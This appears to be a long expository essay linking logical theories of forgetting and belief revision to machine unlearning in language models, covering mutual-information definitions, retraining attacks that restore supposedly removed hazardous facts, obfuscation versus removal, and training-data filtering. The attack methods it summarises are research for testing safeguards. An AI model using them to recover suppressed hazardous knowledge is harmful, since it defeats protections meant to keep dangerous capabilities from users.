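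Suppose Alice has just left her office. Let p be "the door is locked" and q be "the alarm is set". Alice knows p, and she knows that p holds if and only if q does (p ↔ q), because the electrician wired the system that way. She therefore also knows q, so of the four possible worlds, she considers only the one where the door is locked and the alarm is set. To forget p, she must also consider at least one world where the door is unlocked. Definitions of forgetting differ on whether the alarm is set or off in the worlds they add.

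### Deleting the variable

The oldest definition comes from George Boole's work of 1854. As Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, presents it, one takes the formula φ that sums up the agent's knowledge, replaces p throughout by a sentence that is always true (⊤), then by one that is always false (⊥), and joins the two results with "or":

forget(φ, p) = φ[p/⊤] ∨ φ[p/⊥]

Alice's formula is p ∧ (p ↔ q). It reduces to q when p is true and to a contradiction when p is false, so the disjunction of the two results is q. Alice still knows that the alarm is set, but she no longer knows the state of the door or how it relates to the alarm.

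For every open world, Boole's procedure ensures that the world differing only in p is also open. Each remaining combination of other facts then occurs both with the door locked and with it unlocked, which is Sutherland's condition of nondeducibility between p and everything else. Alice therefore cannot rule out either answer by later learning only about those other facts. According to *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014), forgetting a variable produces the strongest consequence of the original formula that is independent of the variable. Because this independence is logical rather than statistical, Alice "rules out no answer" but does not necessarily "have no information".

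Delgrande treats Boole's formula as a method of calculation and defines forgetting as a reduction of the agent's language. An agent that forgets p keeps every consequence of its knowledge that can be stated without the symbol p, including all its beliefs that don't mention p. The definition agrees with Boole's in propositional logic and applies to any logic with a well-defined notion of consequence. Under this definition, Alice can't know that she has forgotten anything about the door, because her language no longer has a sentence for it, just as William III's had none for nuclear war.

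Deleting a symbol does not depend on what the symbol means. If q had been "the door is bolted shut", a paraphrase of p, the calculation would have been the same and Alice would still know q. Making her forget the state of the door requires deleting every symbol that expresses it.

### Giving up the belief

Belief revision theory describes how an agent can give up a belief while its language stays the same. Its standard form is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. *Contraction* by p removes p and as little else as possible from K, producing a smaller belief set K÷p.

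Alice cannot keep both q and p ↔ q, because together they imply p. The theory uses the *remainders*, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Alice has two, one for each world that could return. She keeps q if the door is unlocked and the alarm is set in the returning world, and p ↔ q if the door is unlocked and the alarm is off. A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent keeps what they have in common. If it picks both, Alice keeps only the conditional p → q (if the door is locked, the alarm is set).

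These outcomes protect p against different later discoveries:

| What Alice still knows | If she then learns q | If she then learns p ↔ q |
|---|---|---|
| q | p stays unknown | she deduces p |
| p ↔ q | she deduces p | p stays unknown |
| only p → q | p stays unknown | p stays unknown |

The same applies to an observer who can read Alice's beliefs and already knows the fact at the head of the column. A policy of always selecting every remainder removes far too many beliefs, even though keeping only the conditional looks safest. It brings back all the worlds in which the door is unlocked, including those in which Paris is not in France, so Alice would also lose her beliefs about geography.

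Gärdenfors proposed to settle the choice by *entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by their value in inquiry. A belief x survives contraction by p when "p or x" is more entrenched than p. When x is p ↔ q, "p or x" means "the alarm is not set unless the door is locked". If this is more entrenched for Alice than p, she keeps the equivalence and gives up q. The usual advice is to give up single facts before general laws, and the wiring of the alarm is something like a law, so contraction will tend to keep the equivalence, which variable elimination discards. If Alice then sees on the alarm panel that the alarm is set, she can infer that the door is locked.

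Contraction and variable elimination differ more sharply if Alice starts out knowing only p ↔ q. She doesn't believe p, so contraction by p changes nothing, and she can still infer p if she later learns q. Variable elimination removes the equivalence and leaves her with no knowledge, so she can no longer infer p from q.

An operation is a contraction of this kind exactly when it satisfies six postulates. The most disputed is Recovery, which requires that if the agent drops p and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return. Alice satisfies Recovery because every outcome in the table includes p → q. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she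 had a son and that she had a daughter, although the novel was the only support for either.

Recovery is a defect for a developer who wants knowledge to stay removed, because disclosing the removed fact brings back everything that was removed with it. Logicians have found it hard to avoid. The most plausible alternative for belief sets, *severe withdrawal*, also has an odd consequence. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other.

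### Knowing that one has forgotten

The AGM model leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) points out that an operation on possible worlds can change whether such beliefs are true, and that the AGM postulates do not cover this. Modal logics of forgetting do cover it, because their language contains sentences about knowledge.

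*Introspective Forgetting* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, 2009) models agents who become ignorant of a variable and are aware of their own ignorance and each other's. Beliefs that do not involve the variable remain true. Alice ends up with the two worlds of Boole's method and still knows q. But p remains in her language, and she knows that she doesn't know whether the door is locked, because her ignorance holds in both worlds.

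*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to compound statements and separates forgetting *that* p from forgetting *whether* p. To make an agent forget that p, we keep its existing worlds and add a copy of each in which p is false. To make it forget whether p, we also add a copy of each in which p is true. Alice knew p, so both operations have the same result for her. If Bob knows that the door is *unlocked*, however, forgetting that it is locked only gives him more worlds with an unlocked door, so he still knows that it is unlocked. Forgetting whether it is locked also gives him worlds with a locked door, so he no longer knows. A developer who wants a model not to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, whatever the answer is, therefore needs the "whether" form.

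If the agent's knowledge was consistent and the statement is neither logically true nor logically false, the agent always ends up not knowing whether the statement is true. This holds at every world in the new model, so the agent also knows that it doesn't know. It need not remember that it once knew, and the logic has no past tense to express such a memory.

A compound statement such as "the door is locked and the alarm is set" can become false in more than one way, because either half can be false. Fernández-Duque and colleagues rewrite the statement as a set of clauses joined by "and", and make one clause false throughout the copy. A claim about the agent after forgetting counts as true only if it holds for every choice of clause. If Alice knew both halves and forgets whether both are true, she still knows one of them, though the theory does not specify which. In a stricter version with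 a copy for each clause, she knows neither.

Forgetting something the agent never knew can also have side effects. Suppose Alice knows only that p ↔ q, so the worlds she considers possible are "locked and set" and "unlocked and off". She does not know whether p ∧ q holds. If she forgets p ∧ q using a copy of these worlds where q is false, "locked and off" becomes possible and she loses the equivalence. Fernández-Duque and colleagues therefore also define a version of forgetting that does nothing unless the agent knew the statement. They also prove a form of Recovery. In transitive models, a standard condition, if an agent knew p, forgot it, and then hears a truthful announcement of p, all its earlier knowledge returns, because the announcement deletes exactly the worlds that forgetting added.

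Belardinelli and Zhang's own operation starts with an announcement that something might be true, such as someone telling Alice that the door *might* be unlocked. If she believes that it is locked, she adds worlds in which it is unlocked to those she considers possible; otherwise she changes nothing. Their models also allow agents to be mistaken about their own beliefs, like an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. A chatbot's statement that it does not know something may be wrong in the same way.

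### Ranking the worlds

Both a belief set and a set of open worlds leave out how firmly an agent believes something. Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* add this by giving each world a whole number, with 0 for the least surprising worlds and higher numbers for more surprising ones. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds of rank 0. Alice's ranks might be:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
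| locked, alarm set | 0 |
| unlocked, alarm off | 1 |
| unlocked, alarm set | 2 |
| locked, alarm off | 2 |

To contract by p, Alice lowers the ranks of all the unlocked worlds by the same amount until one of them reaches 0. "Unlocked, alarm off" reaches 0 first, so she keeps p ↔ q and loses q. To remove the variable p instead, she *marginalises*, giving each state of the alarm the lowest rank of any world in which it occurs. "Alarm set" gets 0 and "alarm off" gets 1, so she keeps q and loses p ↔ q, the opposite of what contraction does from the same initial ranks. *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (2021) shows that marginalisation extends Delgrande's definition to ranked belief states, but argues that deleting variables is too narrow to cover forgetting in general.

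The ranks also record conditional beliefs. Alice believes that if the door is unlocked, the alarm is off, because the unlocked world with the alarm off has rank 1 and the one with the alarm on has rank 2. She could forget this conditional by giving both worlds rank 2, and she would still believe p and q. A plain belief set cannot represent this change, even though the change affects which belief she would give up next.

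In *A General Framework of Epistemic Forgetting and its Instantiation by Ranking Functions*, Beierle, Hahn and colleagues (2025) bring these operations into a common setting. They distinguish five general types of forgetting, whose targets include parts of the language, propositions and conditionals. They also define seven concrete operations on ranking functions and check each against postulates from AGM theory and from logic programming, where variable elimination is the main method. Because the operations can start from the same ranking function, differences between their results reflect what each is meant to remove, whereas earlier comparisons had to reconcile operations on different kinds of object.

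### Unlearning as belief revision

Researchers who edit facts in language models have borrowed the aims of belief revision. An edit typically adjusts the weights until a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" gets a new completion, and its designers hope that related answers will change to match while the rest stay the same. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that editing therefore inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. In AGM theory, an agent adopts a belief that conflicts with its old ones by first contracting by the new belief's negation and then adding the new belief. *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, the slides of a later talk by Hase, presents unlearning as the contraction step.

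Hase's example is a model that must unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. This leaves open whether the model should still know how many men have held the office, or who was deputy prime minister that year. Tests of unlearning usually have a forget set of questions that the model should fail and a retain set that it should still answer. Hase objects that these tests ignore desirable ripple effects, and that people disagree about what those effects are. The door and alarm example shows how such a test can go wrong. If the forget set contains p and the retain set contains q and p ↔ q, no agent that draws all logical consequences can pass. A network might pass because it does not draw them all, but anyone who asks it for q and p ↔ q can then deduce p.

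Model editing also requires a choice between remainders. Hase and colleagues ask where the prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, and see no good way to rank the possible answers. Knowing the reason for an edit would often help. In the Cleopatra example, the agent had to give up its belief in both children because the book was a novel. But an edit request normally consists of a prompt and a desired output, without a source or reason.

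Some people want unlearning for purposes other than belief revision. Hase's slides mention preventing data leaks and resisting attacks. These aims are enough for a random password, because hardly anything else follows from it and few other beliefs would need to change. The analogy with belief revision is more useful when the fact is connected to many others.

A more basic objection is that a network has no list of beliefs to revise and no consistent set of commitments behind its answers. Hase and colleagues give several versions of this objection. A model trained on the text of many authors may simulate people with various beliefs and have none of its own, so it is unclear whose belief an edit removes. It may be more like a database, whose inconsistencies are the fault of its builders. Even if it has beliefs, training on fixed text never required it to revise them, so a few more steps of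 similar training are unlikely to make it revise them rationally. However, further training for truthful answers makes a model's claims somewhat coherent, which some philosophers consider sufficient for belief. Models also sometimes learn more readily from sources that have proved informative, which may be a rudimentary ability to revise beliefs.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing one of a model's answers also changes its answers to related questions. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about an invented world, in which, for example, where a person was educated makes certain occupations more likely. A Bayesian model of the same text provided the correct probabilities after each edit. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a linked question, the model got that answer right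 only 1% of the time. Even before editing, its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that an edit can change one answer without changing anything that follows from it.

One defence of the analogy uses the philosopher Isaac Levi's idea that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion. This makes logical omniscience harmless, but it does not help with inconsistency. If a model's answers contradict each other, classical logic commits it to every sentence. Recovery then requires that adding p back restore the contradiction, so whatever remained after contraction must have implied not-p. If such an agent forgets that the door is locked, it ends up believing that the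 door is unlocked. In the modal accounts, an agent with contradictory knowledge has no open worlds, so there are none to copy. Fernández–Duque and colleagues prove that their operation cannot make such an agent consistent, so it still "knows" p after forgetting it.

Halpern and O'Neill's definition of knowledge by local states avoids this problem. The actual world is always among the worlds that would have led to the same weights, so the network's knowledge in this sense is consistent even when its answers are not. To make the network forget whether p, an edit must produce weights that training and editing could also have produced in a world where p has the opposite truth value. Whether it does so depends on what training and editing would have done in that other world, which nobody can determine from the edited network alone.

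## Removing the answer to one question from a model's weights

Whether an edit has made a network forget a fact depends on what training and editing would have produced if the fact had been different. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use this comparison to define removal, then base an experiment on it. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the true answer, or from 1949.

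### The same weights whatever the answer

Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U an unlearning process that turns θ into new weights U(θ). According to Deeb and Roger, U fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

To see what this requires, imagine a world in which the WHO dates from 1949 and every text that gives the year says so. Developers there train a model and apply U exactly as developers do here. The trained weights differ predictably between the two worlds, because the training text differs. If U has removed the answer, the weights after unlearning no longer do. They may still differ at random, since two training runs in the *same* world also end with different weights. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of the possible results: every set of weights u must satisfy

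p(u | 1948) = p(u | 1949).

This is Shannon's condition on cryptograms applied to the model's weights, so it does not require choosing a prior probability for 1949. It covers every observer who has only the weights, whatever their computing power.

A model that declines to discuss the WHO fails the test for not knowing the year if its weights still differ between the two worlds. A model trained to state whichever year is wrong always fails, because its answer depends on which year is right. Training the model to say 1949 in both worlds makes its answer uninformative, but traces of the original answer may remain elsewhere in the weights.

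### Why the answer must be impossible to guess

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Someone who knows what the WHO is and has a rough sense of history knows that it isn't a million years old. If the ensemble included such ages, a model with the same general knowledge would have information about the answer even if it had never read the founding date.

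Let B be the general knowledge that the developer wants the model to keep. If someone can still read B from the weights after unlearning, the data-processing inequality gives

I(U(θ);Y) ≥ I(B;Y).

If B contains information about the answer, the right-hand side is above zero and no unlearning process can satisfy the definition without destroying B. A developer could instead require I(U(θ);Y|B) = 0, but would then have to specify everything that belongs in B. The problem does not arise when the choice is between 1948 and 1949, because a general understanding of twentieth-century institutions does not make either year much more likely than the other.

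B must exclude anything that reveals the year indirectly. For example, a news report on the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 reveals it as surely as an encyclopedia entry does. Such reports differ between the two imagined worlds, so U must remove their traces too.

### Many facts in place of many worlds

Training a second model in a world with altered dates would be very expensive. A developer normally has one set of weights, from a world in which Y has one value, and cannot estimate probabilities from a single case. Deeb and Roger use many facts instead of many worlds. Suppose a test has several hundred four-option questions, with the right option in a random position. The position varies from question to question much as Y varies from world to world. If the weights contain no information about any of the answers, no method of reading them should find the right option more than a quarter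 of the time on average.

The substitution assumes that training and unlearning affect all the facts alike, and its result is an average. If a model retains one fact out of 157 and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy rises from 25% to only 25.5%, a change too small to notice. An average score near 25% therefore cannot show that the model has lost the date of the WHO in particular.

The facts must also be independent, so that it should be infeasible to guess any one of them from the others and the rest of the training data. Deeb and Roger randomly split such facts into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. An attacker who has the weights and the facts in T then tries to recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger do this by retraining the model on T and testing it on V. If unlearning has trained the model to withhold or garble dates in general, retraining on T reverses this, and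 the model can again produce any answers in V that are still in its weights. Retraining cannot teach the model those answers, because T contains no information about them.

Earlier tests retrained a model on the removed facts and counted how many steps it took to relearn them. Deeb and Roger object that this number has no reliable baseline, so nobody can say how quickly a model must relearn the facts to show that they were still in its weights. If the model is instead retrained on one set of removed facts, T, and tested on a separate set, V, the baseline is the score it would get by guessing.

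The attack can expose some answers that are hidden in ways the definition permits. Suppose an unlearning method picks a random number from 0 to 3 and shifts every answer that many places along its list of four options, wrapping around at the end. Someone who sees only the weights cannot tell which option is right for any question, so I(U(θ);Y) is 0 for each question separately. But anyone who also knows a single fact in T can work out the number and undo every shift, so I(U(θ);Y|T) is 2 bits. The number acts as the key of a one-time pad, reused to encrypt every answer. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, but an attacker who wants dangerous facts will often know some of them already, so limiting I(U(θ);Y|T) is safer.

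Deeb and Roger define the developer's aim as choosing U to minimize the expected accuracy of the most successful attack on V. An experiment can only try particular attacks, so the accuracy it finds is a lower bound on the best attack's accuracy.

### What retraining recovered

Most of Deeb and Roger's experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They built four datasets of multiple-choice questions and divided them into splits of 157 questions. They used four splits (628 questions) as T and one as V.

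- *Years* asks for the dates of twentieth-century events. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the other options are 1971, 1973 and 1978.
- A second dataset groups questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, into categories that share little information.
- A third comes from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger discarded questions that tested skills or seemed to overlap, which left 785 of 3,260.
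- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not have met these in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning, a short later phase.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. *Gradient difference* adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the facts to be forgotten while reducing it on other text. *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject and preserves them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so a method had to affect the facts and not just one format. They limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

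RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then reversed most of the effect. For all the facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining still restored a high score on *Years* when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure.

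On the birthdays, RMU again left most of the accuracy recoverable, but the recovery rate after the other two methods was below 35%, which is close to chance. Guessing scores 25%, so if the original model scored 80%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 31%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Random birthdays are also unconnected to anything else in the model, which may leave fewer traces to remove. Deeb and Roger advise researchers to test unlearning on facts from pretraining, though only one dataset supports this advice.

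An early version of that dataset led to the opposite conclusion. It mistakenly gave some names more than one birthday, and retraining recovered the supposedly removed information. Deeb and Roger found the error after a reviewer asked about duplicate names.

Deeb and Roger also checked that learning the birthdays in T does not help a model answer questions about those in V. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after retraining on T. Guessing would give 25%, and part of the excess probably comes from keeping the best of many runs, which raises the score even if the model is guessing. They could not run the same check with Llama 3 on the other three datasets, because it had already learned many of those facts. The independence of those datasets' questions therefore depends on how Deeb and Roger selected and filtered them.

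Retraining might also fail to expose an unlearning method that suppresses each fact separately instead of training a general tendency to suppress. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays it was trained to suppress. They first taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers, which kept the answers in place, and applied gradient difference to the second half while making the model keep a different set of birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the rest. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

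### Converting accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts these scores into information. With four equally likely options and an error rate of e, the answers carry at least

2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3

bits. At 80% accuracy, e is 0.2, h(e) is 0.72 and e log₂ 3 is 0.32, which leaves at least 0.96 bits out of 2.

| Accuracy on four options | Least information about the answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 bits |
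| 20% | 0.01 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 35% | 0.04 bits |
| 80% | 0.96 bits |
| 83% | 1.07 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

In the stress test, the guaranteed information rose from 0.04 to 1.07 bits per question, although the attacker added no facts from V. A recovery rate differs from the share of information recovered. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 70%, which guarantees 0.65 bits, about two-thirds of the original 0.96.

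The guaranteed information is zero only at 25%. A model that scores 0% must contain some information about the answers, because it couldn't consistently avoid the right option without it. An observer who knows that the model always picks a wrong option can rule out whichever one it picks. If the model consistently ranks the right option last, an observer who knows this can choose that option and gain the full 2 bits.

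Some unlearning methods push models in this direction. Gradient difference rewards ever larger error on the true answer, even after the model reaches chance. Training on incorrect answers has a related defect. Deeb and Roger's version used one false sentence for each wrong option, so a model that memorised all the sentences could identify the right option as the one they never mentioned. The data-processing inequality does not prevent U from *adding* information about Y in this way, because the new weights depend on Y through the unlearning data as well as through the original weights.

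In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that after unlearning, one of their models gave the right answers to cybersecurity questions an average probability of 20.2%, below the 25% expected by chance. Retraining on T raised it to 37.2%. The dip below 25% may be noise, since V contained only about 41 questions, but ranking methods by the lowest score before retraining would have placed this one too high.

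### As uncertain as a model that never saw the fact

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, propose a different standard, based on the uncertainty in the model's predictions. Suppose the question is where the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born. The model assigns a probability to each possible place, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty. Unlearning succeeds if this entropy is about the same as in a model trained on the same data without the fact.

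This standard compares two models in the actual world, so it requires no ensemble of worlds. It targets what Sun and colleagues call obfuscation, in which a developer hides the true answer by moving probability from it to a few false ones. The model then remains more certain than one that never learned the answer. If a later question excludes those false answers, the true one may become the most probable again.

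However, entropy does not depend on *which* answer has the highest probability. Suppose a model trained without the fact gives Berlin a probability of 0.7 and gives 0.15 each to Vienna and Rantzau, the true birthplace. An "unlearned" model that gives 0.7 to Rantzau and 0.15 to each of the others has exactly the same entropy. The entropy standard rules out such a model only when the model trained without the fact gives every answer the same probability, because the entropy is then at its maximum and only equal probabilities can match it. So the entropy standard also works best for questions that are impossible to guess.

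The two standards can disagree when a model is confidently wrong. If a model answers New York whatever the truth is, its answer carries no information about the truth but has too little entropy to pass Sun and colleagues' test. Conversely, a model can give all options equal probability while its weights still contain the right answer.

Sun and colleagues' method, DF-MCQ, generates multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model until its probabilities for the options are equal, while training it to keep its original probabilities on questions about other people. This doesn't require knowing which option is right, so it avoids the second route to Y that training on wrong answers opens. Sun and colleagues compared DF-MCQ with WHP⁺, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. On questions with five options, where chance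 is 20%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74% originally, 37% after WHP⁺ and 19% after DF-MCQ. The entropy after DF-MCQ was at its maximum. For one pair of people, WHP⁺ raised the score from 49% to 72%.

The yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret. The model obfuscated with WHP⁺ answered "yes" to every suggested answer, true or false. Sun and colleagues count this as 100% accuracy on the true ones, but a "yes" to everything gives no information about which suggestions are true. The DF-MCQ model said "yes" to 78% of the true suggestions and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. This gap may be noise, since there were only 23 true suggestions, but if it is real, the model's answers still carry some information about the truth.

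Sun and colleagues also treat refusal as a sign of unlearning, and the DF-MCQ model refused to answer 93% of open-ended questions about its targets. But they had adjusted its learning rate until it refused, and a model can refuse to state what it knows. They tested only the model's answers to questions, so their results do not show what retraining could recover. They acknowledge there is no sharp boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, since endless false answers would eventually amount to removal.

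### What a failed recovery leaves open

Deeb and Roger state that their test cannot prove removal, since a score near chance shows only that one attack failed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing the facts in T might not expose those in V. Reading answers from the hidden states can also miss facts, since it sometimes fails on RMU models that still reveal them under a cleverly worded prompt.

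An attempt at recovery may also fail because the attacker did not try hard enough. Deeb and Roger examined a model protected by RepNoise, a technique meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. By searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected model. Testing with such a search takes a lot of compute.

The test also requires independent facts, so Deeb and Roger could not apply it to a skill such as programming, where practice on one part tends to teach the others. They concede that safety may not require complete removal. Making a fact sufficiently hard to reach could be enough, but developers have repeatedly overestimated how hard their models were to break.

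### Newer unlearning methods

Xiao and colleagues applied the same test to newer methods and found much less recovery. They first looked for the reason that retraining works so well. A model's internal activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, with small variations along thousands of others. They found that unlearning mainly shifts the activations along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of this shift. In their simplified mathematical model, the fraction reversed along a given direction after t steps is about

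1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. A shift along a low-variance direction therefore takes far longer to undo. Their method removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective, which pushes the changes into the remaining ones.

On *Years*, the original Llama 3.1 8B model scored 68.4%. RMU lowered this to 33.0%, and retraining on T brought it back to 64.3%. The new method, combined with two other recent techniques, lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 30.9%. Guaranteed information was 0.60 bits per question in the original model, 0.49 after RMU and retraining, and 0.01 after the new combination and retraining. The MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.8%.

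Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which retrains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. Someone who had the original model would not need this attack, but it tests whether the answers can return when retraining directly targets the changes that unlearning made. On the cybersecurity questions, the score of a model unlearned by simple gradient ascent returned to its original level, while the score of a model unlearned by the new method rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

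These are failures to recover the answer, and they have the limits that Deeb and Roger described. Xiao and colleagues' formula describes how *slowly* retraining undoes a change, and retraining could be slow even if the answer is still in the weights. They add that signals from different training examples cancel out along the low-variance directions, so more steps might not help, but this argument too covers only attackers who retrain on related examples. They also chose the number of directions to remove partly by how well the model resisted retraining, so they tuned the method against the same attack they used to judge it. They did not test it against cleverly worded prompts or against quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory, which has restored unlearned knowledge in other models.

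### Leaving the fact out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to remove a fact by never training on it. If no training text depends on Y, the weights don't either, so I(θ;Y) = 0 and no test is needed. Any filter used to exclude the fact must treat both imagined worlds alike, for example by deleting every sentence that gives the WHO's age. Deleting only sentences that contain "1948" would leave the correct date in place in the other world. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for an existing model, but a developer can filter the data before training a new one.

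In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to decide whether to discard some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the models performed as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

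The questions used to test what the filtered models didn't know were guessable. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the standard four-option test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models scored at about chance level.

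The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, over ten times more than models protected after training could withstand. Unlike retraining on T, this attack may teach the model the facts under test, so a recovery would not have shown that the weights already contained them. That makes the lack of recovery more impressive. But filtering affects only the weights, so the models could still use the forbidden information when the prompt contained it, for instance from a search tool.

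O'Brien and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the filtered models on false documents about the forbidden biology. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because biology-like text helped them exploit clues in the questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less encouraging result in *DETER*. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on text with most of the medicine filtered out, then measured how well each model predicted unseen medical articles and how much fine-tuning on other medical articles it needed to match an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining. So little text can hardly contain the medical facts that filtering removed, so either the model had already learned much of the medicine from documents the filter missed, or predicting medical articles depends largely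 on style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues' questions about particular facts seem a better measure of knowledge, although their models were also larger and their subject narrower.

Glarou and Jaggi then added suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a batch of the removed medical documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed at the largest model size from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens, compared with only 0.15 million when RMU was applied after filtered pretraining. Suppression also made the correct answers to medical questions much less probable than filtering alone did. However, suppression could be worse than filtering alone by Deeb and Roger's definition, because the suppressed documents contain the answers and so make the final weights depend on them again. A complete filter would have prevented that dependence.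 Whether anyone could read the answers from the weights depends on whether suppression made the right answers less probable than the wrong ones, or made all medical text equally improbable.

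## Removing one patient's record from a trained model

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a hospital's database does not remove its influence on a model trained on it. To define what must be removed, researchers compare a model trained on the record with one trained without it. The test in the previous section instead compared worlds that differed in a fact, such as the founding date of the WHO.

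Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records to recognise a rare lung disease. One of the records belongs to Nadia Berg, an invented patient who has the disease. She later withdraws her consent. Let the target variable Y, her *membership*, be 1 if her record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. Her diagnosis is a separate variable.

A model can reveal whether Berg's record was in the training data without revealing her diagnosis, or the reverse. If the weights included a count of the training records, someone who knew that the other 9,999 patients' records were included could tell from the count whether hers was too, but would learn nothing about her lungs. If a second hospital had contributed a copy of her record, the model could still contain her diagnosis after losing every trace of the first copy.

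### Matching the retrained baseline

The usual standard is the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch on the other 9,999 records. Because training is partly random, *exact unlearning* compares probabilities. For every set of weights m, it requires

p(m | trained on all the records, then unlearned) = p(m | trained without Berg's record).

Both sides have the same records except for Berg's, and the probabilities come only from the randomness of training and unlearning. To express the condition as mutual information, let a coin toss decide Y. If Y is 1, the hospital trains on all the records and then unlearns Berg's; if Y is 0, it trains without hers. Exact unlearning means I(M;Y) = 0 for every possible dataset, so even an observer who knows all 10,000 records cannot tell from the final weights M which procedure produced them.

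The equation for exact unlearning must hold whatever Berg's record says, so once the other records B are fixed, the distribution of the unlearned weights M cannot depend on her diagnosis. This means that I(M;diagnosis|B) = 0. The unconditional information I(M;diagnosis), which Deeb and Roger require to be zero, can still be positive if other people's records make her diagnosis predictable.

A hospital can achieve exact unlearning by saving copies of the model during training, returning to the last copy made before training reached Berg's record, and continuing training without her record. If her record was in the first batch, this takes as much computation as starting again. Alternatively, the hospital can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their results, so that deleting a record means retraining only one model.

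Because these methods are expensive, researchers also define approximate versions. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, call unlearning *ε-certified* if

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(m) log [ p(m) / q(m) ] ≤ ε,

where P is the distribution of the unlearned model and Q that of the retrained one. The quantity D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are the same. Their definition allows the unlearning algorithm to use the trained model, the deleted records and some summary of the full dataset. If the summary were the whole dataset, the algorithm could ignore the trained model and simply retrain.

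*Certified removal*, as Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) present it in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, limits the probability of every set T of possible models:

P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε P(unlearned model in T) + δ,

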